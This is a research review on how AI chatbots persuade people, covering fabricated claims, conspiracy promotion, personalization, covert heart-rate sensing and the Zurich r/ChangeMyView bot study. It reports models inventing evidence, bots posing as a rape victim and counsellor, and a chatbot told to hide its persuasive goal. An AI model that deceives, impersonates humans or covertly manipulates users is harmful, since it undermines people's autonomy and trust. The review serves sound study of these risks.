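In the British conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, meaning they were rated above 50 out of 100. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The instruction to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

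The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive options. They used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effect, based on their combination of model, training, instruction and personalization. These shifted opinion by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. They averaged 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

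When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o went from roughly 7 accurate claims per conversation to 17, and from 2 inaccurate ones to more than 10. The extra true claims might account for all the extra persuasion, so these figures don't show that lying makes a model more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that neither this study nor the one by Lin and colleagues claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

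The comparison between conditions suggests that false claims added little to persuasion. In the last experiment, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 pp more persuasion, but each false claim with 0.30 pp less, so adding a false claim was associated with almost no net change. These figures have the same weakness as the others on information density. A condition with many false claims may have persuaded less because it used a worse model.

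Hackenburg and colleagues also tested lying directly by telling Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the study, to use fabricated information in some conversations. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts (−0.73 pp, P = 0.157), but the share of inaccurate claims rose only from about 25% to 27%. The model either mostly didn't follow the instruction or was already making things up without being asked. Since the instruction hardly changed how much it lied, the experiment can't show whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

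### When the evidence is on one side

For most political issues, a model can find facts to support either position. Conspiracy theories are a harder test because most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. They kept the 3,996 attentive participants whose belief was between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

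| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 pp | −12.1 pp | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 pp | −12.9 pp | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 pp | −11.0 pp | 5.9% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, and the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. These experiments had no control group, but belief barely changed in the control groups of earlier experiments.

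Telling the model to be accurate reduced its success at promoting theories by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. Promotion became less effective for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often argued against the theory instead, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 percentage points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. By a rough calculation, the refusals account for a little over 3 of the 7 percentage points lost, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

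This is some of the best evidence that the content of claims matters more than their number. The number of substantive claims hardly changed, averaging 12.6 per conversation with the standard model and 12.0 with the accurate one. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions, because each sample was recruited separately. But the drop is large, and it occurred only when the model argued for the theory.

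The results also suggest why fabrication seemed to help here but not in the political conversations. A model arguing for high-speed rail has plenty of genuine evidence to use, but one arguing that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft has very little, so forbidding it to lie rules out its most persuasive claims. On this reading, models persuade people with evidence that looks relevant and convincing, and lying helps only when they lack true evidence of that kind.

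Even so, the model could persuade people with surprisingly few lies. When it followed instructions both to be accurate and to promote the theory, it still raised belief by almost 8 pp. It did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, which checking each claim separately would not catch. For example, a model could truthfully describe cases of government secrecy and let the reader infer that another cover-up is likely.

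People did not seem good at noticing when they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and said they had heard more new information. This is another reason for caution about the link between feeling informed and being persuaded, because invented facts are always new to the reader. But after a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 pp, to below where it had started.

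The fourth experiment used newer models with their ordinary safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 pp when told to promote a theory. Claude was the most persuasive of the three even though it had the lowest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 pp. Developers can therefore make a model that resists this kind of misuse, but three of the four had not done so at the time.

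Lin and colleagues found a related imbalance in elections. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), discusses the problem, and Nature Asia (2025) quotes their warning that models can spread such inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful. The inaccuracy did not consistently make the models less persuasive. Their effect on votes was larger for the right-wing candidate in Canada but smaller in the US and Poland.

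### Who is easier to persuade

People did differ in how far a model could move them. Costello and colleagues combined their four experiments and used machine learning to look for characteristics that predicted the gap in final belief between people who heard arguments for a theory and those who heard arguments against it. The gap was 17.5 percentage points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter.

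Attitudes to AI best predicted how far people's views moved. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users moved less. Party, conservatism, religion, race and age were not reliably related to persuadability, although campaigns and researchers most often use these traits for tailoring. Knowing who trusts AI could help a campaign decide whom to send to a chatbot, but it would help tailor the chatbot's arguments only if people who trust AI also respond best to different arguments than other people do.

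## Would a richer model of each person change the result?

In most of these experiments, the models were given only a few traits of the people they were meant to persuade, a starting opinion, and perhaps a sentence or two of reasons for it. Teeny and Matz expect richer psychological data to work better. Whether they are right depends on why the gains have been so small. People may differ little in what persuades them, the data may be too limited to show how they differ, or models may use the data badly.

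In the earlier formula for choosing among equally good messages, the gain is proportional to the spread in people's responses times the correlation between predicted and actual responses. That correlation is itself a product:

correlation achieved = best correlation the data allow × correlation between the model's predictions and the best possible ones

Having little data about each person lowers the first factor, and using the data poorly lowers the second. The table gives three invented cases with ten messages, all of which produce the 0.43 percentage point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

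| What limits the gain | Spread in responses | Best correlation the data allow | Model's use of the data | Gain with perfect data | Gain with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People differ little | 0.5 pp | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Data are thin | 2 pp | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Model uses data badly | 2 pp | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 pp | 2.2 pp |

If people differ little in what persuades them, neither longer profiles nor better models will help much. If the profiles contain too little information, the same model should do clearly better with longer ones. If models use the information badly, a longer profile will add little, but a better model should get more out of a short one. These causes can also combine, in which case fixing only one would help less than hoped.

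Evidence is mixed on how much people differ in what persuades them. Coppock's experiments suggest that they differ little, while Tappin and colleagues found that targeting messages had a large benefit for one of the two policies they tested. There is more evidence on how well models use data about people.

### How models portray groups

To tailor a message to someone's traits, a model needs to predict fairly accurately what people with those traits think. Researchers often check this by having models answer survey questions. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of OpenAI's models matched some groups better than others. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), the models best matched groups resembling the people who had rated the models' replies during training. The models' answers also varied less than real people's.

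Those models are long out of date, but newer research describes similar problems. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that models can come close to a population's average opinion while missing much of the range of opinion within it. The groups they misrepresent vary arbitrarily between models and topics.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested how well four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict real people's survey answers from their demographics. The respondents came from two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. The paper compared the models' predictions with a simple table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. No model was more accurate than the table on the American questions, and on the international ones every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

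The models also greatly exaggerated how much demographics matter. Politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Someone who used the models to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The most capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

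*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) seems to find the opposite problem. Replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real views. But a model can make demographics look too important even if its groups are no further apart than real ones, simply because its answers vary too little within each group. Suppose that differences between political groups account for 1.5 units of variance and differences within them for 98.5. If the standard deviation within groups shrinks to a tenth, the variance within them shrinks to 0.985, and politics explains

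1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.985) = 60%

of what remains. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found that the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too wide.

A model with such a distorted picture will often be wrong about its readers, as Hackenburg and Margetts suspected GPT-4 was. The evidence is indirect, though, because imitating a survey respondent is a different task from persuading one. A model could imitate people badly and still produce arguments that persuade them.

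### Five hundred answers per person

A "digital twin" is a model that has a lot of information about one person and tries to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared people's answers with those of their twins.

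| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and random guessing scores 0.629. Adding hundreds of answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It did raise the correlation by about a third, which matters more for targeting because correlation measures how well the model can tell people apart. If long profiles improved predictions of persuasion in the same proportion, a gain of 0.43 pp would become about 0.6 pp.

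The twins seem to have made poor use of the information they had about each person. Their answers were much closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to those of the real people. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall. But some of the error was unavoidable, because real people don't answer consistently.

Interviews may be more useful than questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study in which twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on General Social Survey questions, while twins built from demographics scored 0.74. Both scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues caution that outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

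A model can also have accurate information about a person and use it unhelpfully. In *Personalized to Persuade*, GPT-5.4 used the same arguments against the experts on flood barriers with everyone, but explained them to some participants through analogies with their work, studies or hobbies. Without a warm tone, these analogies made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts (P = 0.03). With a warm tone, the analogies didn't have this effect, but that version was still no more persuasive than the one with neither analogies nor warmth. The analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the barriers. The experiment tested only this way of using personal information, so it doesn't show whether choosing different arguments for different people would have worked.

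### Being told what someone thinks and having to find out

Theory of mind is the ability to understand other people's behaviour in terms of what they know, believe and want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game to test whether a model can use this ability to plan how to persuade someone.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which for an AI policy might be safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

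The researchers chose the facts so that revealing everything would fail. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target initially prefers C and would switch to A after learning two particular facts, but would prefer B after learning all of them. So two facts are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

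(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the second is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The best result, with n = 6, is only 7.5%.

The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" version, but had to ask or infer it in the "hidden" version. The researchers compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders against three kinds of target. The first was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always picked the best proposal for its assigned values, given the information it had. The second was people playing the same role for a bonus, and the third was people choosing according to their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

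| Target | o3, revealed | o3, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | Human persuader, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 was good at choosing which facts to reveal when it knew the target's state of mind, but no better than chance when it had to discover it. When the target's state of mind was hidden, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, whereas human persuaders asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning with theory of mind, though they acknowledge that it may have failed for other reasons, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead or dealing with such an uncooperative partner.

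Against people with assigned values, o3 asked even fewer questions in the hidden version, about two questions for every five games, and still won half the time. The researchers calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of those games if the program had learned the same facts and made the choice instead, so o3 must have persuaded people in ways that wouldn't have worked on the program.

People made this easier in several ways. They volunteered what they cared about, so o3 didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, but a person could switch to help the persuader without losing anything. People also sometimes chose a proposal that was better for both sides. People with their own values could change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. A persuader can make an argument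 like that to anyone without first working out what they think.

Knowing the target's state of mind may still have helped o3 persuade people. When people were assigned values, o3 won 15 percentage points more often in the revealed version, but with only 78 games the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +37 points. When people used their own values, the difference was 51 points, based on just 41 games. The researchers had excluded more than half of that experiment's games because the target's first choice didn't fit the values inferred from a survey. When they relaxed the exclusions, the difference was no longer significant.

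The results against the program show that a model can use information about a person very well if it is the right kind. o3 was told what the target knew and wanted on the question at hand, which is much closer to a person's reasons than to traits such as age and party. But this information is unusually valuable here, because revealing the wrong fact even once can lose the game. In a conversation about high-speed rail, an argument that doesn't suit the listener usually does much less damage, so the 59-point advantage against the program is weak evidence of how much such information would help in political persuasion.

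### Heart rate and pupil size

A model could also adapt to signals that people don't deliberately send. Wei and colleagues had 24 people wear virtual reality headsets while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. Each person had four conversations on different topics. In two of them, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Before the third conversation, participants learned for the first time that the chatbot could use these signals.

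While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale with the signals than without them (0.66 to 2.17). Once they knew about the sensing, the difference was 0.33 points and no longer significant.

Across all the conversations, sensing was also associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The researchers found no clear evidence that this difference changed once people knew about the sensing (P = 0.20). Knowing may therefore have affected how persuasive the chatbot seemed to people more than how much it changed their opinions, although the study was small and the conversations in which they knew always came last.

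The extra shift is nearly 10 pp on a scale from 0 to 100, more than twenty times the average gain from personal data in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. But the interval runs from about 1 to 18 pp, and only an estimate above about 8 pp would have been significant, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Turning sensing on also changed the prompt, which then told the chatbot to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. In the preliminary test, these instructions alone produced signs of emotional adaptation in only 15% of judgments, far fewer than with the data, so the data clearly affected the writing. But the chatbot may have misread people's emotions. It also asked fewer questions with sensing on, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without sensing. A more assertive style might have persuaded people regardless of their readings. Giving the chatbot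 the same instructions with another person's readings would show whether it mattered that the readings were the person's own.

### Memory and weeks of contact

Commercial assistants can now remember earlier conversations, so they may learn far more about a person than they would from a survey. Two large experiments randomly varied this kind of memory, but their reported results mainly concern its effects on people's relationship with the AI.

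In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships every day for five days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a long survey for another, and neither for a third. People clearly noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the model or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

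After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the model's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory group's model had no stored memories yet, so the instruction to personalize probably caused that group's drop. All groups then became more inclined to take advice, and the survey group did so fastest. The number of personal details people shared also rose faster with memory than without it. If that result holds up, a model with memory may gradually collect better data.

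In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked with a model every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about UK policy. Giving the model access to past chats had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, or on their emotional and social health. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points out of 100.

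*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated persuasion in 770 Italians, who had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same topic, such as climate change, and rated how much their opinion had changed. It did not compare personalized with generic conversations. *MERIT* (2026) covers more than ten years of interactions for each persona, but chance life events in a simulation drive how the personas change.

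No published experiment appears to have tested whether access to a long history of real chats makes a model better at changing people's opinions. Nor does any appear to have tested the effect of personality inferred from someone's writing, or of memory built up over weeks of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues note that their study did not cover inferred traits or sources such as email and browsing history. So the existing data may still be too thin.

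Memory could help in a way that a profile can't, by recording how a person reacted to earlier arguments. Suppose that ten approaches work equally well on average, that each person's true response to them varies with a standard deviation of 2 pp, and that random variation from one conversation to the next has a standard deviation of 10 pp. If a model tries each approach k times, its estimates will correlate with the person's true responses by

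√(4 ÷ (4 + 100/k))

Trying each approach once takes ten conversations and gives a correlation of 0.20, for a gain of about 0.6 pp over a generic approach. Trying each four times takes forty conversations and gives a correlation of 0.37, for a gain of about 1.1 pp. An assistant that someone uses every day might have that many conversations with them, but a political campaign seldom would. The model would also need a way to tell whether the person's opinion had changed.

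Repeated conversations might also increase persuasion even if the model has no memory of earlier ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so another conversation could restore some of what had faded. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to give the comparison group the same number of conversations with a model that has no memory.

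### Predicting an opinion and changing it

Predicting what a person will think or do is different from changing their mind. A model that can predict Maria's opinion of the heat pump subsidy can't necessarily choose the best argument for her, because that requires predicting how her opinion would differ after hearing one argument instead of another.

Suppose Maria supports the subsidy at 20 out of 100 and Tom at 70, and the same argument would raise both by 8 points. Predicting their final opinions of 28 and 78 requires a lot of knowledge about them, but persuading them with that argument requires none.

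The difference can be very large across a population. Suppose that starting opinions have a standard deviation of 25 pp and the effects of an argument have one of 2 pp, and that the two are unrelated. The variance of final opinions is then

25² + 2² = 629

Differences in how people respond to the argument account for only 4 of the 629 units of variation in final opinions, or 0.6%. A detailed profile could therefore predict nearly all of that variation without helping to choose arguments.

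A small gain from personal data in persuasion experiments is therefore weak evidence of how much detail prediction requires. The 0.43 pp figure measures how much the data helped a model change opinions, which depends on that 0.6% and on how well the model used it. Predicting people's opinions depends mostly on the other 99.4%. Results from the interview-based twins suggest that more detail can improve these predictions considerably, while results from the twins built from 500 answers suggest that it often doesn't.

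A model that accurately predicts what a person will do also can't necessarily influence them. A campaign might know from Maria's history that she will vote against the subsidy, without knowing any argument that would change her vote.

Changing someone's mind may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people, using conversations with AI to influence opinions and behaviour, including signing real petitions and donating money. They found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Providing information helped explain the changes in attitude, but they found no evidence that it helped explain the changes in behaviour. Experiments on changing opinions may therefore be a poor guide to which personal data, if any, would help a model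 get people to act.

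## Does a small gain from personalization matter outside experiments?

Most participants in these experiments were paid, so nearly all of them read the message or talked with the model. Outside an experiment, people could scroll past the message or close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the long, information-filled conversations that changed opinions most are also the ones people are least likely to have voluntarily.

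Experiments also tend to leave out the opposing campaign. Suppose both campaigns in a referendum reach the same voters with equally good chatbots. If only one personalizes, it gets the average gain of 0.43 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but if both do, the gains roughly cancel. Each campaign still has a reason to personalize, to avoid falling slightly behind, but the result of the vote would hardly change.

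### Getting people to talk

A person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore estimate the effect of a campaign in two steps:

people persuaded = people reached × share who accept exposure × effect per exposure

Two experiments with 10,417 people measured the effect per exposure. Conversations with Claude were about as persuasive as videos of people making the case. Both raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later.

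The researchers then tried to recruit people for such conversations through advertisements on Meta. They spent $199.74 on the first advertisement and got 55 conversations. The second offered people $1 to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
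|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, with $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Campaign video on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the videos only because the researchers discounted the videos' experimental effect but not the chatbots'. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would carry over to the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%, but assumed 100% for the chatbots. With the experts' median answer of 14%, a video would have a lasting effect of 0.7 percentage points and cost about $7 per voter. The researchers acknowledge that their figures may make the chatbots look better than they are, because people on Prolific seemed more willing to engage than people on Meta.

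Chatbots were also much harder to use on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, whereas YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers.

Newer models are more persuasive once people are talking to them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, conversations raised support for the lower college fees by 20.3 pp, compared with 13.5 pp for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Conversations arguing against a $15 minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 pp, compared with 5.9 pp for a video. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the result from the 2025 study (9.7 pp), adjusted for differences between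 the two samples.

These leads of 7 to 8 pp are far larger than the gain from personalization, but they apply only to people who have agreed to talk. When 99% of people don't accept the invitation, a chatbot that is about twice as persuasive as a video has less total effect than the video, unless the video also loses nearly all its effect outside the laboratory.

Chen, Kalla and Le also found no overall advantage in telling models to use facts and evidence, the most effective instruction in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 moved opinion by 11.0 percentage points with it and by 20.4 points when simply told to persuade. A campaign could therefore gain much more from testing its model and instructions than from collecting data about voters.

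### Does personalization hold people's attention?

Personal data might be more useful for inviting people to a conversation than for persuading them during it. If 88 of every 10,000 people accept a generic invitation, a personalized one that attracts 92 would help a campaign as much as raising the effect of every conversation from 9.4 to 9.83 percentage points. Small improvements in recruitment are probably easier to achieve than small improvements in persuasion, and they are certainly easier to measure.

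No published experiment appears to have tested whether personalized invitations bring more people into political conversations with AI. Older research on advertising gives mixed results. The review *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025) describes a 2015 study in which people clicked more often on Facebook advertisements that matched their interests than on generic ones. When the advertisements also used their age, gender and location, people clicked less often. In another 2015 study, banner advertisements did better when they showed products from a person's shopping cart than when they showed products the person had only viewed. A shopping cart contains what someone has nearly decided to buy, and campaigns seldom know anything so specific about a voter.

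A field trial in Beijing found that personalized messages changed behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 233 university residents weekly reports on their electricity and hot water use (*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*). One group also received suggestions that a model wrote for each resident. This group used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day than a group that got only a text report (P = 0.014), and its engagement was more sustained and focused on saving energy. But the other reports contained no suggestions, so a generic list of tips might have worked just as well.

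There is little sign that personalization keeps people talking. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, who were free to leave early, sent slightly fewer messages when the model had information about them. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice, people's views of the model's usefulness and competence depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Participants earned $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus for completing all five sessions, so the study can't show whether personalization would have brought them back without pay.

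### The secret experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it, so commenters already have their attention. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of comment, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For generic comments, the models received only the post. For personalized comments, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The community-style comments came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate comments,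 and an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Written by forum users | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

Personalization added 1.2 percentage points over generic comments. Both kinds of comment could answer the reasons people gave in their posts, so the experiment tested only what using their traits adds. If the 478 posts in the analysis were evenly divided between the three conditions, the 95% interval for the 1.2-point gain runs from about −7 to +10 points. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take about 16,000 posts per condition, so the experiment was much too small to show whether using traits helps.

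The lead over forum users is far larger, but it isn't a fair measure of AI's advantage, because each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts and the bots could lie about who they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that the bots claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience, in 43% of the released comments. The release doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so outsiders can't check whether the bots did this more often in personalized comments. The researchers also left out more than half of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because those posts were later deleted. If people tended to delete their posts after replies they disliked, the published success rates are too high.

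The draft did not go through peer review. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and the researchers then decided not to publish it.

The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the bots had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were debating with humans. In their instructions for guessing people's traits, which appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

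The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They said that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that forum users ask for opposing arguments, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university initially called the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers later said they regretted the discomfort they had caused and had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

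The importance of the subject is a weak defence of the personalized comments in particular, because the researchers profiled people without asking them, in an experiment that was unlikely to show whether the profiles helped.

### A million conversations

Suppose a campaign holds a million conversations with an average effect of 9.4 percentage points, and personalization raises this to 9.83. Suppose also that opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moves by the same amount. Then 94,000 people cross the midpoint without personalization, and another 4,300 cross it with personalization. Changing their opinion on one issue may not change how they vote. If the extra effect fades as fast as the rest did in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, about 1,500 to 1,800 of the 4,300 will still be across the midpoint a month later.

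The main difficulty would be finding a million people to talk to. At the rate Chen, Kalla and colleagues achieved with their paid invitation, the advertisement would have to reach about 113 million people to recruit that many.

Without personalization, the campaign would need 4.6% more conversations, or about 46,000, to achieve the same total effect. At $2.39 to $3.68 each, these would cost between $109,000 and $168,000. Personalization therefore saves money if it costs less than about 11 to 17 cents per conversation. Putting facts the campaign already has into a chatbot's instructions should cost less than that.

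Collecting new data could easily cost more. The survey Akbulut and colleagues used to build people's profiles took a median of 26 minutes. At $20 an hour, that comes to $8.67 per person, about fifty times what the gain is worth in this example. Having a model guess people's traits from their public posts, as the Zurich researchers did, is much cheaper but produces more errors.

Wrong guesses about people's traits matter because the possible gain from personalization is small. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to the wrong traits did 3.1 percentage points worse than generic ones. If a right guess gains 0.43 points and a wrong one loses 3.1, guesses have to be right 88% of the time for tailored messages to do as well as generic ones on average. The threshold is probably lower in conversation, where people can correct the model.

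### What happens when people notice

Personalization could also backfire by making people realize that someone is trying to influence them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how this realization affects persuasion. 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies that had produced relatively large effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Some participants saw no label, some saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including an instruction to hide its persuasive goal.

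| What people saw | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 pp |
| AI label | 13.1 pp |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 pp |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Seeing the instructions halved the effect. It also made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. The researchers revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal together, so the experiment can't show which of these put people off.

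The loss of almost 7 pp is about 16 times the gain from personalization. If a remark that seemed too personal made one more person in every 16 realize what the chatbot was doing, and this had the same effect as reading its instructions, the gain would disappear. But noticing personalization may have a smaller effect. In Carrella and colleagues' research, warning people that they were being microtargeted did not eliminate the advantage of microtargeting.

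Using a chatbot may hurt a campaign's reputation even among people who never talk to the chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of a campaign contacting people who disagreed with it. Respondents rated outreach by an AI chatbot as less acceptable than outreach by a human, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, and thought worse of the organization behind it. But they were just as willing to take part, so openly using AI may not reduce the number of people who accept an invitation.

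Commercial advertisers face a similar risk. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred AI-written ads to human-written ones 59.1% of the time overall, but recognizing an ad as AI-made was associated with a drop of 21.2 percentage points in preference. People who dislike AI writing may be quicker to spot it, so recognition may not have caused all of the drop.
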